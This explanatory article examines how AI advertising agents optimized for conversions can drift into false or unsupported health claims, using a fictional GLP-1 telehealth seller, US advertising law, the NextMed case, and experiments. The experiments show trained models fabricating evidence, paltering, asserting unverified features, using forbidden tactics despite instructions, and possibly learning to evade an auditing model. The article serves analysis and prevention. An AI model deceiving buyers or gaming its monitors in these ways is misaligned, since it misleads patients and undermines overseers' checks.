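# When AI marketing agents optimized for conversion make unlawful health claims

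## AI marketing agents and the law on health advertising

An AI marketing agent is a system that writes advertisements, shows them to the public and uses the results to choose what to write or show next, with little human input. The advertiser gives it a goal, usually a count of conversions, which are actions the advertiser wants viewers to take, such as purchases or sign-ups. US law forbids deceptive health advertising no matter who or what wrote it, and in most civil cases the government doesn't have to prove that the advertiser meant to deceive. If an agent tracks only sales, its data don't show whether the claims that produced them were true, so a company can end up running unlawful ads that no employee wrote, requested or read.

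Online sellers of GLP-1 drugs are a good example. These prescription drugs treat diabetes and obesity, and the main brands are Ozempic, Wegovy, Mounjaro and Zepbound. Demand for them is very high, and US regulators have objected in detail to the wording of the ads.

### The agent's loop

Suppose a company called Quillmere Health sells monthly subscriptions for a version of semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, that a pharmacy mixes to order. (The company and all its numbers are invented.) Quillmere gives an agent a short brief with the product, price, audience and daily budget, and asks for as many paid sign-ups as possible. The agent writes 40 variants of the ad with different headlines, text and images. Some lead with price, others with convenience or results. An advertising platform shows each variant to 5,000 people, and tracking code on Quillmere's checkout page reports which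 of them signed up.

One careful variant, "Ask a clinician whether compounded semaglutide suits you," brings in 20 sign-ups, a conversion rate of 0.4%. Another, "The same medicine as Wegovy for a third of the price," brings in 35, or 0.7%. Only two of the 40 variants made this comparison to Wegovy, but both did well. The agent moves most of the next day's budget to the top few ads, drops the rest, and writes 40 new variants modeled on the winners. Now 25 of the 40 include some form of the Wegovy line. In the third round, the agent is mostly testing Wegovy lines against each other, including "identical to Wegovy" against "similar to Wegovy."

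Claiming that a product is the same as an approved drug is one of the things that get sellers into legal trouble. Nobody at Quillmere asked for such a claim, and the brief never mentioned Wegovy, but the agent had data on each variant's sign-ups and none on its accuracy. A human copywriter who tests headlines has the same incentive, but writes fewer of them and has at least read each one before it runs. Researchers have begun to use persuasion experiments to test whether real AI models behave like Quillmere's agent.

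### What the platforms offer in late 2026

Quillmere could buy every step of this loop today, and Google's version probably needs the least human involvement. Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* describes a setting, on by default, that writes extra headlines and descriptions based on the advertiser's website. Google runs its own text only when it predicts that the text will perform better than the advertiser's, and it reviews and refreshes the text at least every 48 hours. According to Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions*, which covers the same feature in search ads, a new line can run as soon as the system generates it, and the system removes lines that perform poorly. The advertiser can find the lines in a report and delete any it dislikes. Google's system therefore already generates and selects short text without anyone approving each line.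 Quillmere's agent also models new lines on past winners, which Google doesn't describe its system as doing.

In search campaigns, advertisers get this feature by turning on AI Max, a larger package that includes it. Google has been moving some advertisers to AI Max on its own initiative. AdExchanger quoted a notice saying that campaigns with the older automatic-text setting would upgrade automatically from September 2026.

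Google checks the accuracy of its generated text against the seller's own website. According to Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns*, quality models make sure the text has a basis in the landing page, the page a viewer reaches by clicking the ad, so a page about shampoo won't produce headlines about makeup. Google tells advertisers to keep that page accurate and lawful and to monitor the ads. If Quillmere's page carried the Wegovy line, a headline repeating it would presumably pass this check.

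Meta has gone further in opening its ad platform to outside agents. In July 2026, it let any developer with a Meta app connect an AI agent to advertisers' accounts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to other software (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*). Such an agent can create and edit ads, pull performance reports, and run A/B tests, which compare versions of an ad on separate groups of people. The agent can therefore run the whole loop of creating, testing, and revising ads, writing the copy and making the decisions itself. The account's owner can limit human involvement or increase it through settings that restrict the agent to reading data or require approval for its changes. Levitan and Patel suggest starting with these restrictions and widening the permissions "as confidence grows."

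Ads that an agent creates with Meta's command-line tool start out paused, as do campaigns that agents create on X. The pause is a real safeguard if a person has to activate the ad. On Meta's tool, though, the agent that wrote the ad can also activate it, and *Introducing Ads CLI* (Holstein, Mayberry and colleagues, 2026) advertises options that suppress every request for confirmation so that the tool can run unattended. New text also triggers Meta's own review of an ad, according to Meta's *Best Practices*. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* makes advertisers responsible for previewing text that Meta's models write and disclaims any warranty of that text's accuracy.

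Other products cover parts of the loop. Google's *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (2026) presents an assistant that sets up a campaign from a request as short as "find new customers for my hair care products," then explains what worked and recommends the next step. In August it was still in beta and available only to English-language accounts. Moser (2026), in *Evolve your marketing with new AI tools*, described the marketer as staying in charge. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's equivalent is gaining a memory of what the advertiser tried last quarter. Amazon Ads' Creative Agent generates ad concepts, images and video from a seller's product pages. OpenAI now sells advertising inside ChatGPT, and its guide *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* advises "a high volume and diverse set of ads" for each offering. It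 also asks for honest copy and warns that OpenAI may reject misleading ads.

Anthropic (2026) describes how one of its own marketers, Austin Lau, works in a way close to Quillmere's loop. Lau built a plugin that produces dozens of ad variants with one click, and a second workflow in which the company's model drafts search-ad copy using data on how earlier ads performed. He revises the wording with the model and reviews the file by hand before uploading it. Anthropic is promoting its own product here, but the account does show a working loop in which a person can catch a bad claim before it goes out. It is unclear how many advertisers leave out that review, because the platforms' pages describe what the tools permit, not which settings customers choose.

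### GLP-1 drugs, compounding and telehealth sellers

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. Semaglutide (Ozempic for diabetes, Wegovy for obesity) acts on the receptor for that hormone, and tirzepatide (Mounjaro and Zepbound) acts on the same receptor and on the receptor for a second gut hormone. Both drugs reduce appetite and slow stomach emptying. In the manufacturers' main obesity trials, people on the highest doses lost on average about 15% of their body weight with semaglutide and about 20% with tirzepatide, over roughly 16 months. Those results are for the approved products at the tested doses.

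A compounded drug is one that a pharmacy or an outsourcing facility prepares itself. An outsourcing facility is a larger plant that can mix drugs in bulk without waiting for individual prescriptions. Compounding is for patients whom the approved version of a drug doesn't suit, such as someone allergic to an inactive ingredient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review compounded drugs for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. The FDA also points out that they are not generics, which do have its approval. Much misleading GLP-1 advertising relies on the public not knowing this.

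Federal law normally bars compounders from making what are essentially copies of commercially available drugs. Congress made an exception, meant as a stopgap, for drugs on the FDA's shortage list, and by the end of 2022 both semaglutide and tirzepatide were on that list. The brand-name drugs were hard to find, their list prices were about $1,000 a month or more, and many insurers didn't cover them for weight loss. Compounders could lawfully make copies, and a large business grew up selling them online for a few hundred dollars.

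The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025, and the last grace periods for compounders ended that May. A pharmacy may still prepare a version with a change that a prescriber judges to make a significant difference for a particular patient, and many sellers turned to "personalized" doses and mixtures with added vitamins. The current dispute is over whether these are real medical variations or just copies. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that in September 2026 the FDA warned a major compounding pharmacy that it had broken the law by making copies in "inordinate amounts." *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (Parduhn, 2026) reports from an industry conference where defenders of compounding argued that it widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual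 version, while critics raised doubts about safety and efficacy. The end of the shortages changed less for advertising than one might expect, because the shortage exception covered only making the drugs and never permitted a seller to call a compounded drug FDA-approved or present it as equivalent to Wegovy.

The company named in the ad is often a telehealth seller, which runs the website, marketing and billing but neither prescribes nor makes the drug. A clinician, usually from a separate medical practice, reviews the customer's questionnaire and decides whether to prescribe, and a pharmacy under contract mixes and ships the drug. Quillmere is a company of this type. Its agent writes claims about a drug that Quillmere has never made or tested, for patients it doesn't treat, so other firms hold most of the facts that would support or disprove those claims.

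### Who polices the ads

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the general consumer-protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, and Section 12 prohibits false advertising of drugs and certain other products. The FTC considers an ad deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't approve drugs, but its powers cover the whole offer, including prices, reviews and cancellation terms. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Uses Its Consumer Protection Powers to Regulate Sellers of GLP-1s* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes how the FTC used these ordinary powers against NextMed, a telehealth company that settled charges over its weight-loss claims, among other things.

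The FDA polices drug advertising through the offense of misbranding. For most drugs, misbranding concerns the labeling, and a separate provision governs ads for approved prescription drugs. Under section 502(bb) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2013, a compounded drug is misbranded if its advertising or promotion is "false or misleading ..." A false or misleading ad can therefore make it unlawful to sell the drug, even if the pharmacy mixed it perfectly. The FDA usually begins with a warning letter, and it has sent these to telehealth sellers as well as to compounders.

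Each state has its own statute against deceptive trade practices. The attorney general enforces it, and consumers can often sue under it too. State boards also license the pharmacies and clinicians that telehealth sellers depend on. Crowell & Moring expected state agencies to use their consumer-protection powers against GLP-1 sellers much as the FTC had.

Competitors can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which also covers false advertising that injures a rival's business. Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, and Eli Lilly, which makes Zepbound, have both sued sellers of compounded versions under it. Both companies have money and a strong motive to read the ads closely. But a competitor generally has to prove that a claim is false or misleading, whereas the FTC can also act when the advertiser had no adequate evidence for the claim.

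### False, misleading and unsubstantiated claims

A false claim is untrue as written. If Quillmere's agent writes "FDA-approved compounded semaglutide," the claim is false whatever the quality of the product, because the FDA doesn't approve compounded drugs. Anyone who knows this can spot the error from the text alone.

A misleading claim creates a false belief, sometimes even when its words are true. "Made with the same active ingredient as Wegovy" may be chemically accurate, but a reasonable reader could take it to mean that Quillmere's drug has passed the same tests and works equally well, which nobody has shown. Whether such a claim is misleading depends on what people will understand from the whole ad, including the picture of the vial and what the ad leaves out.

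An unsubstantiated claim is one for which the advertiser lacks adequate evidence when making it. An example is "Quillmere members lose 18% of their weight in six months," written when Quillmere has never collected its members' results. Under the FTC's approach, the ad would be unlawful even if the figure turned out to be right, because a factual claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. Detailed rules govern how much evidence is adequate for a health claim. The agent can't tell whether the claim is substantiated by reading the ad, because that depends on the evidence in Quillmere's files.

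### Claim drift

Claim drift is a rise over time in the share of an agent's ads that contain false, misleading or unsupported claims nobody asked for. In the Quillmere example, the share of variants with the Wegovy line rose from 2 in 40 to 25 in 40 in a single round. A model that invents a statistic in its first batch of copy has made an error, and a serious one in a drug ad, but this is drift only if such claims become more common in later rounds.

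Deliberate fraud with AI tools differs from drift, although the resulting ads can look alike. A seller who tells a model to invent a doctor's endorsement or fabricate before-and-after photographs has asked for the falsehood. In such cases, the share of deceptive ads may be high on the first day and never rise. A case falls between fraud and drift when a manager at Quillmere notices the Wegovy lines in the weekly report, likes the sales figures and does nothing. The problem began as drift, but it becomes harder to call it that each week the manager lets the ads run.

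Neither the FTC's basic deception standard nor section 502(bb) requires intent, so liability doesn't depend on whether a seller set out to deceive or its AI agent drifted into unlawful claims, though knowledge can raise the penalties. The difference matters more for prevention, because a company whose agent has drifted has reason to install checks on the agent's copy and act on what they find, while a fraudulent seller would switch them off.

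## How optimizing for conversion produces false claims

Conversion data can push an agent's ads toward false claims through selection or training. In selection, the model that writes the ads stays the same, and sales figures affect only which versions of an ad keep running. In training, engineers, or software they have set up, use the results to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what it writes) so that it produces more text like the ads that sold.

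Quillmere's agent works by selection, as would most agents that a seller connects to its ad account. Training requires access to the model's parameters and a large stock of results, so it is easier for platforms like Meta and Baidu, which have both built ad-writing models this way. A seller could also train an open model, whose parameters anyone can download. False claims are easier to remove when they come from selection. If an account has filled with Wegovy lines, deleting them and the record of their success removes the problem, at least until the loop produces and selects them again. A trained model can keep making similar claims in the next campaign, even for a different product.

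### Forty variants and one winner

Suppose again that there are 40 variants, this time with rounder numbers. Thirty-six are sound, and their true conversion rates average 2.0%. The other four make a claim that Quillmere can't support, and their true rates average 2.4%. Within each group, the rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because some headlines and pictures work better than others for reasons unrelated to truth. What is the chance that one of those four converts best of all 40?

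The probability that one of the four unsupported variants has the highest conversion rate is 61%, although they make up only 10% of the pool. The calculation assumes that the rates follow a bell curve. For every possible rate, it multiplies the probability that the best unsupported variant has that rate by the probability that all 36 sound variants fall below it, then adds up the results. The figure is high because the best unsupported variant converts at about 2.71% on average, compared with about 2.64% for the best sound variant. With 36 sound variants, one or two will probably be unusually good, but that doesn't quite make up for the group's lower average.

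Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Chance that the best converter is unsupported |
|---|---|
| No change | 61% |
| Unsupported variants average 2.2% | about 30% |
| Standard deviation is 0.6 points in both groups | about 30% |
| Only one of the 40 variants is unsupported | 23% |
| 400 variants, 40 of them unsupported | 83% |
| Unsupported variants average 2.0%, the same as sound ones | 10% |
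| Unsupported variants average 1.8% | 2% |

Halving the sales advantage has the same effect as doubling the spread, because only the ratio between them matters. The row with 400 variants is the most relevant to AI. Unsupported claims are still 10% of the pool, but the top sellers in a bigger pool are more extreme, and the group with the higher average supplies a larger share of those extremes. An agent that writes ten times as many ads therefore selects more strongly for whatever sells, even if its goal stays the same.

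If unsupported claims sell no better than sound ones, selection doesn't favor them, and they win 10% of the time. If they put buyers off, selection removes them. So the argument depends on whether such claims sell better, which arithmetic can't settle. "The same medicine as Wegovy" seems likely to sell better because it promises a famous drug at a lower price, but a claim so exaggerated that buyers laugh at it seems less likely to.

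The table also assumes that the agent knows each variant's true conversion rate, but in practice it has only a sample. With 5,000 viewers per variant, as in Quillmere's first round, the sampling error on a 2% rate is about 0.2 points. This noise weakens the selection for unsupported claims but doesn't reverse it, and the chance that the apparent winner is unsupported falls from 61% to roughly 50%.

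Repeating the selection strengthens the effect further. Suppose the agent keeps the top five variants and writes 40 new ones that make the same kinds of claim in the same proportions. On average, about two of the top five will be unsupported, so the unsupported share rises from 10% in the first round to about 40% in the second. It passes 80% in the third. This calculation assumes that each new variant inherits its type of claim and that everything else about it is drawn at random again. Because the agent keeps only five variants per round, the unsupported share in a single account can also rise by chance, even when such claims have no sales advantage. One account's history is therefore weak evidence that unsupported claims sell better.

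Experiments with real people have tested the effect of selecting replies for persuasiveness, although they concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 issues. In some conversations, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, picked the one it scored as most persuasive. For open models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.3 percentage points. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike.

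Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which persuaded 27% better than a plain instruction to be persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model that crams in more facts will probably get more of them wrong. If health ads work the same way, "lose 18% in six months" will persuade better than "lose weight," but it needs a trial to support it. The effect may be smaller in ads, because the same experiments found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, and most ads are much shorter.

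### Training models on simulated sales

Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) tested the training route on sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*. They started with two small, open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 electronics products, using descriptions from Amazon, with instructions to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description." Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts on a pair of pitches and chose one.

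El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept whichever of two pitches most of the simulated customers chose and trained the model to write more like it. This amounts to Quillmere's selection step with training added. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch, so that it could learn which parts appealed to them. They then tested the trained models on another 1,024 products and had GPT-4o flag the pitches that misrepresented the product.

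In the table below, the sales gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against its untrained version exceeded 50%.

| Model and training method | Sales gain (points) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
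| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the sales increase and raised deception by only 5.7%, while text feedback produced the 14.0% rise. The sales figure means that the trained model won about 56% of its contests with the untrained one, not that it sold 6.3% more units.

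The relative rises look large partly because the starting rates were low. Out of 1,024 pitches, Qwen's increase from 0.91% to 1.43% is a change from about 9 bad pitches to 15, and Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% is a change from about 23 to 27. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times. In two of those gradings, Llama's rate was 2.54% both before and after text feedback, so the 14.0% rise comes entirely from the other grading.

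El and Zou found better evidence when they repeated the experiment with simulated customers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Llama's misrepresentation rate under text feedback rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and it was higher in all three gradings. Across both sets of customers, both models and both methods, the average rate rose in all eight comparisons. This consistency is some evidence of an effect, but the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and products.

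Misrepresentation didn't rise in proportion to sales. With the first set of customers, Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation and almost no gain in sales. With the second set, its sales improved by 4 to 8 points, while misrepresentation barely changed.

One example shows that a small added detail can make a pitch false. For a Garmin watch case, the untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials," and after text feedback it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

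El and Zou ran the same procedure on election speeches and social media posts, with mixed results. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing invented figures nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for an audience's approval can therefore make a model more accurate in some settings.

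The researchers also checked whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches. Thirty-eight paid participants compared Llama's pitches for 49 products before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. The simulated customers' choices had predicted almost the same rate. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned from simulated buyers carries over to real ones, but the statistical test treated the choices as independent even though each participant made about 25. The participants didn't judge the pitches' accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the false details helped the trained model win.

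### Claims whose truth the model doesn't know

An experiment with shopping assistants found much larger effects. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two small Llama models before and after training on users' immediate satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In each test, a shopper wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest product. That information confirmed that the product had the feature, confirmed that it didn't, or left the question open.

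Before training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of the cases where the information was missing and in 11.8% of those where the feature was absent. After training, those figures rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The cases with missing information most resemble unsubstantiated advertising. Quillmere has no data on its members' weight loss, and when the trained model lacked information like this, it usually claimed what the customer wanted to hear.

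Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead. It became more common after training, and the harm it did to shoppers, measured by how well their purchases suited them, grew from 0.49 to 0.89. After training, it did more harm than unverified claims. Quillmere's "same active ingredient as Wegovy" line could mislead in this way, and a checker that looks only for false sentences would miss it.

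The experiment rewarded satisfaction ratings rather than sales. In a broader test of 2,400 scenarios outside the shopping setting, each type of misleading language rose by only about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop.

Liang and colleagues found a related effect without training any models. When they instructed commercial models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unverified claims rose by about 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the 40-variant example, this would mean starting with more than four unsupported ads. Instructing an agent only to maximize sign-ups may have some of this effect before the first results arrive.

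### Fabricated evidence in the courtroom game

False claims in free-form text are hard to count because someone has to establish whether each one is true. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by using 1,221 cases from an existing dataset that presents historical trials from London's Old Bailey court as persuasion games. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays the judge, and after each of three speeches it reports the probability that the defendant is guilty. Any witness or document the prosecutor cites that isn't on the list is made up. An advertiser's evidence files could serve the same purpose as the list.

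Wei and colleagues trained Qwen models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score was the change in the judge's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It did not depend on whether the prosecutor's statements were true, although the prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

With a stubborn judge, who started at a 10% probability of guilt, the average increase in that probability went from 49 to 86 points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger. Over 100 training steps, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned tactics per game (those that deceive or coerce) rose by more than a quarter. Training against a more skeptical judge made false information more common. By the end of training, 73% of the smaller model's games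 contained it after training against a judge who started at 50%, compared with nearly all games after training against the stubborn judge.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag. After the first speech, the judge put the probability of guilt at 45% and noted that there was no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In its second speech, the model arguing for the prosecution supplied a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub, even though the collection of trials ends in 1913. The judge had in effect told the model what to invent. An ad agent doesn't usually get written objections, but it can get similar information from its conversion data if ads that address a particular worry sell better.

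Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games and found that misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the judge to adopt a stated belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with success. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with success. They concluded that training favors whichever successful tactics are easiest to find, because the score doesn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones. This suggests that false claims can spread even when a truthful ad would have sold just as well.

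The fabrication also spread to tasks outside the training, including one close to health advertising, in which the model plays a nutritionist trying to persuade a patient to take steps to improve their energy levels. Both models fabricated substantially more claims on this task after their courtroom training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. But the test was narrow, because its 28 scenarios were built from the same five statements about protein, carbohydrates, herbal tea, exercise and water.

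Training also made the models worse at recognizing their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked each version of the model whether they were true. Later versions accepted more of the same claims as real evidence, even though the claims invented later in training were cruder and easier to spot. All versions made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of an argument. In Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, by contrast, internal estimates of the truth stayed largely intact, but the assistant's statements stopped matching them. Both problems make a model trained to sell a poor choice for checking its own copy.

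The game probably exaggerates how well lying works because the judge, unlike real customers, was told that the evidence the prosecutor revealed was always true. The judge therefore had little reason to doubt a surprise confession.

### What reduced the fabrication

Wei and colleagues also tried several remedies, starting with instructions that defined 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Before any reinforcement learning, these instructions cut misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger. Fine-tuning on 614 clean examples helped more. The reductions were 19.2% and 27.2% with examples the models had written themselves, and 45.1% and 16.4% with examples from GPT-5.4-mini.

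Most of this wore off once training for belief change began. The models soon went back to forbidden tactics, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In some transcripts, the model's written reasoning showed that it had registered which tactics were forbidden, but it still used them in its speech.

The effect of penalties lasted longer. Wei and colleagues had an auditing model look for the 11 forbidden tactics and took 0.3 off the score for each one it found. This was a large deduction, because a prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 with the stubborn judge. After 200 training steps, misaligned tactics had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

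The penalties reduced the gains in persuasiveness. Without them, training improved the smaller model's ability to persuade the judge by about three-quarters and more than doubled the larger model's. With penalties alone, the gains were 27.3% and 26.0%, and adding the clean examples raised them to 31.0% and 48.5%. An advertiser who adopted this remedy would probably make fewer sales than with an unrestricted agent, at least for a while.

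Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as dictating the judge's verdict. Distortion, which includes false information and misrepresentation, was harder to remove. Advertisers' legal trouble comes mainly from distortion, so the overall figures overstate how useful penalties would be for ad copy.

Extra training made the models nearly perfect at identifying invented evidence, but they used almost the same number of misaligned tactics per game as they did without it. The reward for persuasion hadn't changed, so the models could recognize a fabrication and still produce it. Detection might be more useful in a separate system that can block an ad.

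The same auditing model set the penalties and measured the results, so a model trained on those penalties might learn to write misleading text that the auditor doesn't catch. Human reviewers checked 30 transcripts, including some from penalized models, and agreed with the auditor on 95% of its decisions. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and its penalized models had only 100 steps of penalty training, while the main results come from models with 200.

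### Advertising models in commercial use

Companies were training models on advertising results well before these experiments. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023), a survey of the field, already described reinforcement learning on performance measures as widely used. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the goal as beating the click-through rate of ads written by people. (Click-through rate, or CTR, is the share of views that lead to a click.)

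Meta has published a large field test of such a model. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta first collected about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their main text, and trained a scoring model to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click-through rate. It then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well. The scoring model was right only about 57% of the time on new pairs, but this weak signal was enough to train AdLlama.

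For ten weeks in early 2024, about half of 34,849 US advertisers had access to AdLlama, and the rest had access to a model trained to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, and its users created 18.5% more variations of their ads. About 4% of the advertisers were in healthcare, pharmaceuticals or biotech.

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views and numbers of ads, but not whether the ads were true. They did see the model exploit flaws in its scoring. After too many training steps, the scores kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant, so the team picked an earlier version. A plausible but unsupported health claim would be harder to spot than repetitive text.

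AdLlama is also a milder case than Quillmere's agent. It was trained on a single batch of past results, and the advertiser had to select every variation before it could run. The reward was clicks, because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. A click commits the viewer to less than a purchase does, so an ad optimized for clicks might do more to arouse curiosity and less to reassure viewers about the product. It isn't clear which reward would make ads less accurate.

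Baidu's system has a goal closer to a marketing agent's. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write ads, using predicted conversions as the reward, and deployed it on the company's ad platform. The share of ad views that led to a click and then a conversion was 9.19% higher than with the system already in use. The researchers also observed that models trained on such rewards tend to repeat a few successful phrases, much as Quillmere's agent settled on Wegovy lines, so they added a penalty for overused wording.

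The reward in RELATE also penalizes factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims, so we can't tell from the result how the conversion reward alone would have affected accuracy. The result does show that a company can penalize misleading claims and still raise conversions, which is more encouraging than the courtroom results. But Wang and colleagues describe turning hard requirements on quality into parts of a single score. Depending on the weights, a misleading claim with a high enough predicted conversion rate could still score higher than an accurate one.

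### Larger models and real buyers

The experiments in which training increased false claims used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern at 4, 8 and 14 billion, but the models behind a commercial agent in late 2026 are likely to be far larger. A larger model may invent less, which would leave fewer unsupported variants to select from. It may also be better at making claims that are true but misleading. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent misaligned behavior. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest models of its time, used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business.

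The use of simulated buyers is the bigger limitation. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented details, which might reduce or reverse the effect. A shopper who receives a watch case made of the wrong material can return it and leave an angry review. If the agent's data include refunds and cancellations, and it counts them, some false claims will no longer improve its results.

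This correction is probably weaker for health products. A Quillmere customer has no practical way to test whether the vial is equivalent to Wegovy. Someone who loses little weight can't tell whether the drug was worse, the dose was wrong, or they would have responded poorly to the brand-name version too. Results also take months, while the agent reallocates its budget every day. But none of the experiments trained a model to sell drugs, so this part of the argument for claim drift is still inferred from electronics, politics and old criminal trials.

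## What regulators found in the advertising of online GLP-1 sellers

Neither the experiments nor the enforcement cases settle whether an agent that sells drugs would drift toward false claims. But the cases show the exact wording that regulators have objected to in GLP-1 advertising, and they give some idea of how long sellers used it before anyone intervened. Nearly all of them rest on accusations that no court has tested. An FDA warning letter gives the agency's view of a website, NextMed settled before any judge ruled on the FTC's charges, and the FTC's suit against Hims & Hers is still pending.

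### NextMed's average weight loss

Southern Health Solutions, a New York company doing business as NextMed, began selling weight-loss memberships in early 2022. Members got access to medical providers who could prescribe Wegovy, Ozempic and similar drugs. In July 2025, the FTC announced that the company had agreed to settle charges over its advertising, billing and cancellation practices. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Southern Health Solutions, Inc*, also names two executives, Robert Epstein and Frank Leonardo, as individuals.

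NextMed's central health claim was that its members lost an average of 53 pounds and 23% of their body weight. According to *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*, the law firm Kelley Drye's account of the complaint, the FTC alleged that NextMed kept no records of members' weight loss and didn't know their starting weights, which are needed to calculate a percentage loss.

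The figure was also suspiciously high. NextMed claimed one and a half times the 15% average weight loss in semaglutide's main obesity trial, though its members took various drugs, or possibly none. The FTC didn't need this comparison, because it charged that the claim was unsubstantiated. Quillmere's invented line about members losing 18% in six months has the same fault.

The FTC made similar allegations about the rest of NextMed's marketing. The company's before-and-after photos showed people who weren't its clients and hadn't used GLP-1 drugs to lose weight. Employees, family members and people hired for the purpose created testimonials about programs they had never used. On the review site Trustpilot, NextMed allegedly posted fake positive reviews, challenged critical ones without basis, and offered customers Amazon gift cards to change or remove theirs. Some customers could get a refund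 only if they agreed to take down a negative review.

NextMed advertised a monthly price, typically $138 or $188, without making clear that it excluded the drug, the lab tests and the consultation needed for a prescription. Members also committed to a full year, with a fee for leaving early. According to the FTC's analysis of the settlement, the company charged them every 28 days, or 13 times a year instead of 12. At the lower price, that comes to $1,794 a year before the cost of any medication.

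Customers noticed the charges early. Kelley Drye reports that in late 2022 the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that collects consumer complaints, contacted NextMed about a marked increase in them. The FTC's complaint followed more than two and a half years later. People were trying to cancel because the membership didn't include the drug, which they could see from a bill. The 53-pound average was harder to check, because a member who lost 10 pounds couldn't tell whether that was bad luck or the average was made up.

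The FTC made the order final in December 2025. It requires NextMed and the two executives to pay $150,000, which the agency expects to use for refunds. That is roughly what 60 to 85 members would have paid in a year, depending on the price they were charged. The order also prohibits the company and the executives from misrepresenting prices or manipulating reviews, and requires them to have reliable evidence for any claim about typical results. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

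### The FDA's warning letters

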